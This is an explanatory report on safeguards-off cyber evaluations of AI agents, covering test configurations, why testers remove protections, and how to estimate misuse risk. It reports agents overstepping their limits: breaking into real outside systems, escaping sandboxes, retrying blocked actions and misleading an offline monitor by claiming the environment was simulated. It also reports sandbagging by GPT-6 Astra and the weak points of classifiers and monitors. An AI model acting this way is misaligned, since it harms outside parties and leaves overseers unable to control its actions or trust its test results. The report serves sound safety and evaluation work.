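# Risks of disabling safeguards during dangerous capability evaluations of AI agents

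## What is switched off in a safeguards-off evaluation

In 2026, AI agents under test acted on real computer systems that nobody had meant them to touch, and in several cases broke into them. The testers, including the developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), had switched off some of the models' safeguards to find out the most harm the models could do.

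A *dangerous capability evaluation* tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a computer network. A tester can evaluate a chatbot by asking it questions and marking the answers. An *AI agent* is a model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps on its own. To test one, the tester gives it a goal and a computer to use, then checks what it managed to do.

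A *safeguard* is any measure that stops or limits harmful action by a model, whether it is built into the model, placed around it or part of its environment. In a *safeguards-off evaluation*, testers deliberately remove one or more of the released product's safeguards. Anthropic calls this standard practice for cybersecurity evaluations, and it was still in use in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models that, with their cyber safeguards disabled, took over the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run.

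The phrase "safeguards off" can mean different things, because several layers stand between a model and the outside world, and different testers remove different ones. Readers need to know which layers were removed to judge what could have gone wrong.

### How a cyber evaluation works

OpenAI's agents were working on the ExploitGym benchmark in July 2026 when they reached the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) draws its tasks from 898 real vulnerabilities, meaning flaws in published software that an attacker might use. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chromium-based browsers and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent gets the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to turn that input into an exploit,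 a working attack that runs code with privileges the attacker should not have.

The *harness* is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it as an agent. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns the results, and repeats until the agent finishes or time runs out. Wang and colleagues mostly used the developers' own coding products as harnesses (Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex CLI for OpenAI's) and allowed two hours per task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) uses the word more broadly for all the controls, monitoring and infrastructure around a test. The narrower sense makes it easier to distinguish the layers.

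The commands run in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The model usually runs elsewhere, as in the design AISI describes in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, where the testing software sends the model's commands into the sandbox. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the agent has, how well the sandbox protects the machine it runs on, and what the agent can reach over the network. A sandbox can protect that machine well and still leave network access unrestricted, which is roughly what happened in AISI's July 2026 incident.

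To score an agent, the test generates a new secret string, called a *flag*, and stores it where only code with forbidden privileges can read it. Submitting the correct flag proves that the agent got in but not how, so a second agent reads the transcript and judges whether the attack used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but only 120 counted as successes because it had got in by an unintended path in the other 90 cases.

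An *out-of-scope action* goes beyond the targets or methods the test intended. Those 90 are mild because each used the wrong method on the right target and harmed nobody. The scoring rule catches them after they happen but does not prevent them.

In ExploitGym's main tests, Wang and colleagues also turned off the target programs' own defences, such as random placement of code in memory. Turning them back on cut the successes of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from 157 to 45. The drop reflects how much harder the programs became to break, since these defences protect the target and are not safeguards on the model.

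### The layers between a model and the outside world

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which developers train a model to decline harmful requests. This changes the model itself, so a tester cannot turn it off with a setting. Wang and colleagues ran their tests under programmes that remove only content filters, and they still counted 36 refusals from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 23 from GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, though these are small numbers for 898 tasks. A model is also unlikely to refuse a request that it treats as a legitimate exercise.

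A *classifier* is a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks prohibited ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives developing malware and writing offensive exploits as examples of what the company's classifiers block. When the classifiers on Anthropic's Fable 5 detect cyber use, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, takes over, so the user may still get an answer. Classifiers are strong against cyber tasks. When Wang and colleagues switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent used any tools. None of the remaining attempts got past reconnaissance.

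Safeguards also include the system prompt, which is the standing instruction a model receives before any task, and the rules that the harness enforces. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says that the prompts in Codex, its coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall to under one per cent of its baseline when the model ran with the production Codex prompt and harness instead of the sparser prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. Because the prompt and harness were changed together, the experiments do not show which change caused the drop.

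Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase boundaries in test prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the agent turns out to have internet access, the second wording doesn't prohibit using it.

Some safeguards review risky tool calls before they run. In Codex's auto-review mode, a second model examines any tool call that needs elevated permissions and either asks the user or blocks it. Claude Code has a similar feature, auto mode, which is useful but incomplete. When Anthropic checked it against the three incidents it had disclosed in July 2026, auto mode would have blocked two of them.

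A live monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout a run, and can alert a person or end the run. Many evaluations have had only a weaker form of monitoring. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but in general it reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards, which may explain what an agent did but cannot prevent it. At AISI, the first warning came from general security monitoring that was not built to watch the evaluation. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since added real-time monitoring.

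The sandbox and the network limits are the outermost technical barrier. Anthropic's default for cyber evaluations is now a hardened sandbox with no internet access, whose only outside connection is to the model. Agents often need to install software, however, and the connection they use to get it can also give them a way out of the sandbox. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct route to the internet, but agents escaped through an internal server that let them fetch software packages.

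Limiting who has access to a model protects against malicious users, but it does not stop an agent from going out of scope while an approved, well-meaning tester is running it. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program let approved security researchers work without the usual filters, and OpenAI restricted the research model behind most of the Hugging Face activity to a small number of its own staff.

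### Three configurations that share a name

A test's *evaluation configuration* is the full set of choices made for it: model version, safeguards on or off, prompt, tools, network access, monitoring and run limits. Published accounts tend to reduce this to a short phrase. Wang and colleagues refer to disabled safeguards, OpenAI (2026) to "lowered safeguards", and the Australian guidance to safeguards "reduced or disabled". Phrases like these are used for at least three quite different set-ups.

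The standard cyber evaluation removes the classifiers but leaves the safety training in place. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models had their safety training but ran without the classifiers and misuse monitoring that accompany general release. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent must break into another machine and retrieve a secret by any method, and the environment was supposed to have no internet connection.

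A *helpful-only model* is a version of a model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. Changing a classifier's settings cannot reproduce this, because the difference is in the model itself. Testers use a helpful-only model when refusals would hide the ability being tested. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on harmful influence campaigns, the fully trained version kept refusing. The helpful-only version attempted the tasks but stayed well below the level needed to run such a campaign autonomously.

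AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models in a July 2026 test on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The developers' classifiers were off. AISI also changed the test environment by deliberately opening a live internet connection so that agents could download tools. The sandbox stayed in place, and no agent tried to break out of it or needed to, because the connection was already open.

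The table shows which layers typically remain in each set-up.

| Layer | Classifiers off, safety training intact | Helpful-only model | Classifiers off, internet open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains | Removed | Remains |
| Classifiers | Removed | Usually removed | Removed |
| Production system prompt and harness rules | Test prompt usually replaces them | Test prompt usually replaces them | Test prompt usually replaces them |
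| Review of risky tool calls | Usually removed | Usually removed | Usually removed |
| Live monitoring | Often only a review afterwards | Varies | Often only general security alerts |
| Sandbox | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Network limits | Remain | Remain | Removed or loosened |
| Limits on who has access | Remain | Remain | Remain |

A tester can combine columns, for instance by giving a helpful-only model an open connection. The actual configuration can also differ from the intended one. Anthropic's capture-the-flag runs were designed to fit the first column, but a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment left the internet reachable. The agents were therefore working under the conditions of the last column, while their prompt described those of the first.

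### Words from the process plant

Refineries and chemical works have deliberately removed protections for decades, and their engineers have established terms for it. When a pipeline is filling a petrol tank, for example, a sensor, some logic and an inlet valve automatically shut off the flow if the level climbs too high. Together they make up a *safety instrumented function*. An *interlock* is a device or piece of logic that prevents an action until stated safe conditions hold. At this tank, it might keep the pump from starting while the level reads high.

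A technician testing the sensor might hold the valve open electronically so that the test does not interrupt the delivery. Deliberately preventing a safety device from acting is a *bypass*. If the ordinary gauge then sticks and the petrol keeps rising, that is a *demand*, an event that would cause harm unless a safeguard acts. Engineers estimate the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that a safety function does not work when it is needed. During a full bypass, that probability is one. The plant therefore posts an operator beside the tank with a radio and a hand-operated valve. This is a *compensating measure*, protection that stays in place for as long as the bypass lasts. Altering the sensor or the valve itself would go through *management of change*, a formal review and approval before anyone touches the equipment.

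In the plant and in the AI evaluation alike, people remove a protection on purpose, for a reason, for a time.

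## Why evaluators remove safeguards

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate the most its models could do in a cyberattack, and so learn what safeguards the models would need. Other testers give much the same reason. It is a good reason to remove refusals and blocking classifiers, but a much weaker one to remove some of the other protections missing from OpenAI's runs.

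### Refusal and inability

A model can fail a test because it is unable to do the task or because it declines to try, and a plain success rate counts both as failures. In Anthropic's influence-campaign tests of Opus 5, the fully trained version would not try, so only the helpful-only version's failure is evidence that the model lacked the ability.

Whether a refusal is a problem for evaluators depends on what they are testing. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), conducted for a network of government institutes, tested agents on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It scored an outright refusal as a pass when the task was openly malicious. That is the right rule for a test of how safely an agent behaves, but in a capability test a refused task is closer to missing data. Technical failures posed a similar problem because they can hide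 whether an agent would have gone on to do harm, so the exercise marked those runs "NA" instead of counting them as safe.

An agent can score much higher without safeguards than with them. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark from which Seah and colleagues took some of their tasks, consists of malicious tasks that each require several tool calls. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues ran agents on it with and without a jailbreak, which is text written to stop a model from refusing. With the jailbreak, refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 85% to 17%, and its average score rose from about 14% to 69%. Using the first score as a measure of ability would have understated it by a factor of about five. GPT-4o refused less to begin with, and its score rose from about 48% to 73%. These figures are a rough guide at best, because the models are old and a jailbreak may make an agent less capable.

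By contrast, the newer GPT-5.4 refused only 4% of the cyber tasks in ExploitGym, so removing its refusals could have raised its success rate by at most four percentage points. Filters had a far larger effect, since OpenAI's defaults cut the number of tasks GPT-5.5 solved from 120 to effectively zero. On this benchmark, a tester who turned off the filters but kept the safety training would therefore see only a slightly lower score than with both removed.

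Evaluators can at least see open refusals in a transcript. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm, also lists sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a test from how it would under real conditions. Switching off a classifier does not prevent this. The framework proposes finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging, or else assuming a cautious upper bound on what the model could have done.

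### Planning for safeguards to fail

Evaluators also remove safeguards because the safeguards may not hold. Users find jailbreaks. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without the developer's classifiers and train it to stop refusing requests. Developers also lift protections themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, includes plans to exempt trusted users from the company's classifiers. Anyone planning for these cases needs to know what the model can do without the safeguards.

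OpenAI's evaluations are meant to approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract, and the method should depend on the access that adversary would have. For example, if the company intends to release the model's weights, testers should fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen material), because outsiders will be able to do the same. This rule seems sensible because it both requires testers to remove safeguards and limits which ones they remove.

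Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, it tested how dangerous the model could be made. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further on biological threat tasks with web browsing and on capture-the-flag exercises. It still did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Tests like this can show that a model isn't especially dangerous even without its refusals, which is useful to know before releasing weights because the release can't be reversed.

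OpenAI treats the result of such a test as a lower bound, though people often call it a ceiling, because better harnesses and techniques keep appearing. Testers also miss things they could have tried. In the published history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its earlier evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Even so, a test with poor tools or too little time could easily understate a model's ability by more than occasional refusals do.

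### A result that decides the safeguards

OpenAI uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

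OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a Capabilities Report, which assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a separate Safeguards Report, which covers the protections and how well they work. If the production classifiers were on during the capability tests, a strong classifier could make a dangerous model look harmless, and the company might then conclude that the model did not need a strong classifier. The obvious way to avoid this circular reasoning is to run the capability tests without the classifier.

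Uncertainty about what a model can do justifies taking product safeguards out of the measurement, but it is also a reason to build stronger containment around the test. How strong the sandbox must be depends on the model's capabilities, which the tester does not yet know. OpenAI anticipated part of this problem in 2025, when it warned in the framework that a cyber-capable model able to act alone for long periods might get around sandboxing and monitoring.

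A developer's assessment of whether a model has dangerous capabilities can change within weeks, as it did for OpenAI's Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports that evaluations over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's monitoring rules already covered training and evaluation runs, and the company then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold (*Path to Astra*).

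Testers cannot know the result in advance, but they can prepare for the worst plausible one. OpenAI already does something similar when classifying models. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public account of how it meets Californian and European rules, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. If testers applied the same caution, they would run a model being tested for Critical capability in containment built for a Critical model from the first day.

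### What the frameworks and the European code require

OpenAI's April 2025 framework is unusually specific among the companies' policies about the test itself. It calls for the highest-capability settings, the best available harnesses and a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the relevant evaluations, which may have to be a separate variant. The framework doesn't prescribe how to reach that rate, so OpenAI does not need a helpful-only version if the ordinary model hardly ever refuses the tasks being tested. A low refusal rate also doesn't require removing monitoring or network limits. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI committed to revising the framework so that it brings together safeguards in training and deployment.

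In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic told its testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the weights were possible, and therefore to test models without safety mechanisms that could hide their capabilities. The version in force since 8 July 2026 centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report must give evaluation results for the models it covers, describe the mitigations in place and assess the remaining risk. The list of required contents does not specify which safeguards should be on during an evaluation.

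Anthropic must also discuss noteworthy cases in which its mitigation practices differed, even temporarily, from those described in its previous Risk Report. It is unclear whether switching off classifiers for a test would count. If it did, Anthropic would already have the start of a public record of such removals, though the record would appear months after they happened.

Google DeepMind puts more weight on what testers add. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in 2025, the company aims to give the models it evaluates suitable scaffolding (the supporting software of a harness) and other augmentations, so that the tests reflect the systems people are likely to build. This helps prevent weak testing but leaves open how testers should handle refusals.

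The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to a direct instruction. Signatories agree to elicit capabilities with state-of-the-art techniques and to match the skill of the misusers they are worried about. They also agree to give evaluators, including independent outside ones, suitable access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists, but they do not have to make one. The clause concerns the version of the model, so it does not justify weakening the sandbox that the model's commands run in.

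### Which removals the measurement needs

Evaluators need to remove a safeguard only if it would stop or weaken an attempt that stays inside the test, as refusals and blocking classifiers clearly would. They can keep a live monitor that only observes, limits on which staff can use the model, and the sandbox, as long as the agent can complete the task inside it.

The case for removing network limits is less clear. An agent that cannot download its usual tools may well score lower. Testers can often install the tools beforehand or supply them from an internal server, though OpenAI's agents escaped through such a server.

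The production system prompt is also a borderline case. An attacker who reaches the model through the company's API, or who has stolen the weights, will write a different prompt, so it makes sense to test without the production prompt when estimating what that attacker could do. But the tester still has to write some prompt, and even one that simulates an attacker's can state which machines are off limits.

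In the July 2026 runs, OpenAI's models lacked the deployed cyber safeguards, the production system prompts and the auto-review of risky tool calls. OpenAI's explanation that it was estimating maximum capability is a good reason to remove the classifiers but a poor one to remove auto-review, because a reviewer that understood the limits of the test could in principle let every legitimate step through. Auto-review may have been left out from habit, since OpenAI acknowledges that its research workloads often run without the protections it uses for customers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, so a model's first tests may take place before that training is finished.

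A safeguard can be absent without anyone having decided to remove it. This can happen when a tester starts from a bare research set-up, rather than from the released product, where switching off each safeguard requires a choice. The tester may then never ask whether the missing safeguard would have affected the score.

### Less drastic configurations

A classifier can record and raise an alarm without blocking anything. This should leave the score unchanged, unless the agent holds back because it believes someone is watching, or staff interrupt a run over a false alarm. Deciding what should set off the alarm is harder. OpenAI found that its production safeguards would have flagged the high-risk ExploitGym outputs as unsafe, but producing working exploits was the assignment. A misuse classifier in recording mode would therefore go off constantly during a successful test. The tester instead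 needs a detector for an agent leaving the scope of the test.

The monitoring OpenAI described in August 2026 is closer to this. OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to automated investigators that use more computing power, which examine the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards.

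OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the amount being monitored.

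That is a substantial price, and close to an hour could still pass before anyone paused a run, which is about half the time that Wang and colleagues allowed for an ExploitGym task. Monitoring this slow could cut short an intrusion that lasts for days, but it could easily be too late to prevent a quick one, so evaluators would still need a sandbox.

Another option is to keep the blocking safeguards and exempt only the test's own targets. Existing exemptions mostly depend on who is doing the testing. In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that safety testing might require adjusted safeguards, and planned to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. It called this vetting a "compensating control", which is similar to what process engineers call a compensating measure. With a target-based exemption, the safeguards would also still apply if an honest tester's agent strayed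 beyond the test's targets.

The tester would need to give the reviewing model a list of the machines and programs in the test, and the model would allow attacks only on those. Checking each tool call is probably better than checking the exploit's text, because the same exploit code could be aimed at any machine, whereas a command often shows its target. Shared services are harder to handle because the agent may download software from a package server but should not attack it, and a simple list of permitted addresses won't distinguish between the two.

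No one seems to have published a measurement of how target-based exemptions affect capability scores. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with auto-review, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs it examined. That work doesn't cover how many legitimate steps the reviewer would have blocked, but a tester could estimate this by replaying successful runs that stayed in scope and counting the interruptions.

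Simulated tools avoid the problem in some kinds of test. Seah and colleagues used tools that simulated actions without performing them, accepting some loss of realism to avoid unexpected effects on the real world. A simulated bank transfer is enough to show whether an agent will commit fraud. Simulation is less useful for testing exploit development, where the target has to be a real program that actually breaks, although testers could still simulate the surrounding network.

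The easiest option is to leave clear limits in the prompt. OpenAI's experiments with its production prompt and harness gave encouraging results on behaviour, but they counted compromises of infrastructure, so they do not show whether the agents also solved fewer tasks. There is reason to expect only a small drop in successes on a benchmark such as ExploitGym, whose scoring rule already rejects attacks that do not use the assigned flaw. If GPT-5.5 had obeyed an instruction to use only that flaw, it would have lost only flags that did not count, and could have kept all 120 of its successes.

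The wording of a safety instruction probably matters. A general appeal to be careful might make an agent hesitate to write the exploit it is supposed to write, while a list of forbidden systems gives it less reason to hesitate. Some evaluators will object that a real attacker would set no limits, and that they want to measure the agent's ability to find unexpected routes. They can build such routes into the test network and make them targets. Evaluators can easily check whether the instruction lowers the score by running the same tasks with and without it and comparing the number of valid solutions.

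## What the results say about the risk of the deployed product

A developer can learn from a safeguards-off test what a model could do for someone trying to misuse it, and what the model does unasked, such as attacking a company that nobody told it to attack. The misuse score is a rough upper limit on how much a customer could misuse the released product. But the rate of unasked behaviour doesn't limit how often the released product could act this way, because that rate can vary enormously with the prompt, the tools and the task.

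### The misuse score as a ceiling

An attacker using the released product should succeed no more often than a tester using the same model with its safeguards off, if both attempt the same task with the same tools, skill and time. The safeguards may refuse the attacker's request, block it or let it through, but they do not make the model better at hacking. This is why people call the tester's score a ceiling.

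This kind of score is an upper bound on what gets past the safeguards at the level of effort tested. OpenAI treats it as a lower bound, which is compatible, because the model could do more with better tools or more time. An attacker with a bigger budget than the tester's could exceed the score. AISI has found that raising the usual caps on an agent's computing power during a test changes how capable the model appears.

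The ceiling will also be too low if the model holds back. Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research such as red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Low scores are therefore less reliable than high ones, because a model that breaks into every target can't have been holding back much.

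### An illustration with invented figures

Suppose a model without safeguards succeeds at a harmful task 60% of the time, and the product's safeguards block 95% of attempts. An attempt on the product then succeeds only if it gets past the safeguards and the model completes the task, which happens 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of the time.

A persistent attacker will try again. If each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.97ⁿ. That is about 46% over twenty attempts, or about 9% if the developer bans the attacker after three.

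| Success rate without safeguards | Share of attempts blocked | Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 95% | 1 | 3% |
| 60% | 95% | 3 | 9% |
| 60% | 95% | 20 | 46% |
| 10% | 95% | 20 | 10% |

By this measure, a strong model whose developer bans people quickly is about as risky as a much weaker model whose developer allows twenty tries. But a ban only works if the developer recognises the person when they open a new account. Someone who opens seven accounts and uses three tries on each gets 21 tries and a 47% chance of success.

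The calculation also assumes that each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, which is doubtful. Some jailbreaks are universal, so they work on a wide range of requests, and in February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for generating them against the best-defended systems. Suppose one attacker in twenty has a jailbreak that always gets past the safeguards, and the safeguards always stop everyone else. They still block 95% of attempts on average, and the average attempt still succeeds 3% of the time. But a randomly chosen attacker now has about a 5% chance of succeeding, whether the developer allows three tries or twenty, so the ban is almost useless. If the jailbreak leaks, every attacker's chance rises to 60% per try. Outsiders can't tell these situations apart if a developer publishes only an average block rate.

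Published block rates give some idea of the real range. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If refusals were the only protection and the success rate without safeguards were again 60%, an attacker with three tries would have about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once with Astra and 57% with Sol. The real products' classifiers should lower both figures, while a jailbreak missing from OpenAI's set could raise them. OpenAI also has the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so a suspicious user's later tries may be less likely to work than the first.

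These are the chances that a single attacker succeeds. If a thousand people each had a 9% chance, about 90 would succeed, and the harm would depend on what they did with the result.

### Combining the two kinds of test

AISI uses *safety case* to mean a step-by-step argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting, such as a planned release or training run. In the simplest kind, the developer argues only from the model's capability ceiling. If the model fails at the harmful task even with its safeguards off, the developer does not need the safeguards to work, and jailbreaks or stolen weights matter much less. AISI's 2024 template for these "inability" arguments explains how to argue, within a safety case, that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before it released the weights supported this kind of argument.

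Once a model can do a dangerous task, as OpenAI concluded about Astra, the developer can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. The developer then has to show that the safeguards are good enough. AISI published principles for evaluating misuse safeguards in February 2025 and an example safety case based on them in May.

To combine the two kinds of test, a developer would first specify the harm and the type of attacker. The safeguards-off test, run with that attacker's tools and budget, gives the upper bound. A red team then attacks the actual product's safeguards and records how often it succeeded, how long each success took and how many accounts it lost. The developer can use these figures to make the calculation above more realistic, but would need to revise the result whenever someone published a new jailbreak or built a better harness.

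OpenAI's separate Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report are natural places for the two sets of evidence. Neither kind of test can show how many people will try to misuse the product or how patient they will be. Estimating this is probably the weakest step in the argument, because the developer has to rely on cases of misuse it has detected, which leave out the people it failed to detect.

### Behaviour that nobody asked for

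In a misuse test, the tester asks the model to do the most harmful tasks and sees whether it can. Nobody asks for unauthorised behaviour, so its frequency depends on how often the agent meets situations that prompt it. A tester who removes the classifiers may still miss the situations most likely to do so, and customers may put agents in many situations that the test did not include. The rate in a test could therefore be higher or lower than the rate in the product.

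Anthropic's experiments on Opus 4.7 show how much the rate can change. The model had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target of its exercise. Researchers restarted the model from points in the original transcript, sometimes after editing what it could see. With no edits, it acted against the company's system in about 69% of re-runs. When they added a domain registration record showing that the business was real and years old, the rate was about 67%. With a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read from the system and changed nothing. With a forceful note from the operator prohibiting access, the rate fell to zero.

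The model and the target were the same throughout. Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, which is probably why further proof made no difference, but it had assumed that it was allowed to attack. A safeguards-off test with a vague prompt could therefore make this model look far more dangerous than it would be for a customer who sets clear limits, and a strict prompt could make it look safer than it would be for a careless customer.

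OpenAI found that its models were more likely to probe the sandbox the longer it let them work on ExploitGym, and some of its runs allowed far more reasoning than its products do. This is somewhat reassuring about today's products, but would be less so if customers began to run agents for longer.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack, but some of its own results are less reassuring. It gave models simulated jobs in software engineering, data engineering and infrastructure operations that were designed to be impossible without probing or breaking out of a sandbox. Nobody asked the models to hack anything, yet Mythos 5 made a concrete attempt to get out in 59% of runs and Sonnet 4.6 in 70%. The newer Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic does not know how often impossible tasks come up in real use, so these percentages can't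 be used to estimate how often the deployed product would do this. The results still show that an agent can try to escape a sandbox without being told to attack anything, and that the choice of model can matter as much as the safeguards around it.

### Replaying the incidents with safeguards

OpenAI and Anthropic both went back to their 2026 incidents to see what their products' safeguards would have done.

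In OpenAI's experiments on ExploitGym, a production harness and system prompt could cut the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The company's technical report attributes the drop to ChatGPT's harness and prompt in one passage and to Codex's in another, so it is unclear whether the figure applies to one product or both. Because the report says the rate "can drop" by this much, a hundredfold reduction may be the best case. Even a reduction that large could still leave a problem at scale. If agents without these protections compromised infrastructure in 10% of runs (an invented figure), a hundredfold reduction would leave one run in a thousand, and Anthropic notes that evaluators run cyber evaluations many thousands of times.

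OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face runs with auto-review and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but a live agent may try something else after an action is refused, and a recording can't show what the agent would have tried.

Anthropic tested several safeguards on three of its four incidents. Besides the classifiers and auto mode, it tried an offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards and is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage.

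| Incident | Released cyber classifiers | Auto mode | Offline monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 uploads a malicious software package | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Internal research model breaks into outside systems | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 7% of actions | Flagged it, probably only because the model mentioned the harm |
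| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Would have blocked it | Would have denied 55% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |

The classifiers had a perfect record, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, in response to the instructions, probably because these described an offensive hacking exercise. They would have stopped a well-behaved agent at the same point. Anthropic therefore also scored the agents' actions without the instructions, and each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript. One flagged turn is enough to end a session. If each turn had an independent 40% chance of triggering the classifier, an agent would get through ten turns only about 0.6% of the time. A long cyberattack is therefore much harder to get past a classifier than a single question. But the classifiers are designed to detect hacking, so these results are weak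 evidence about an agent that oversteps its authority while doing ordinary office work.

Auto mode comes closer to testing whether an agent is exceeding its instructions, and its results were more mixed. Mythos 5 often tried to get around a refusal with a similar action, though auto mode usually blocked that too. Anthropic suggests that the 7% figure may be low because the attack looked much like a normal exercise, and auto mode was instructed not to block intended exercise activities. If so, an exemption written for legitimate testing also let through much of an attack on outsiders. Evaluators who want to exempt a test's own targets from blocking should probably check for the same problem.

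The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly claimed in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted the claim. Reading an agent's reasoning usually helps a monitor, but when Anthropic showed this one only the inputs, tool calls and results, the share of actions it flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

The developers ran all of these tests on their own products, using incidents they already understood. Anthropic's new live monitors catch the behaviour reliably, but the company built them after the July incidents to detect escapes from test environments, so a new kind of incident would be a harder test. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It seems fair to conclude that the released safeguards would have made these particular incidents much less likely, but the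 exact figures call for caution until outsiders run the replays themselves.

### The Astra result of December 2026

AISI's test of OpenAI's Astra models is an example of a result that is hard to interpret without knowing the configuration. The test used a cyber range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built the range with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Each agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no account on it, and had to recover the scrambled form of the password for the main administrator account in the research division.

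GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence, but at $168 a run an attacker could easily afford to try again.

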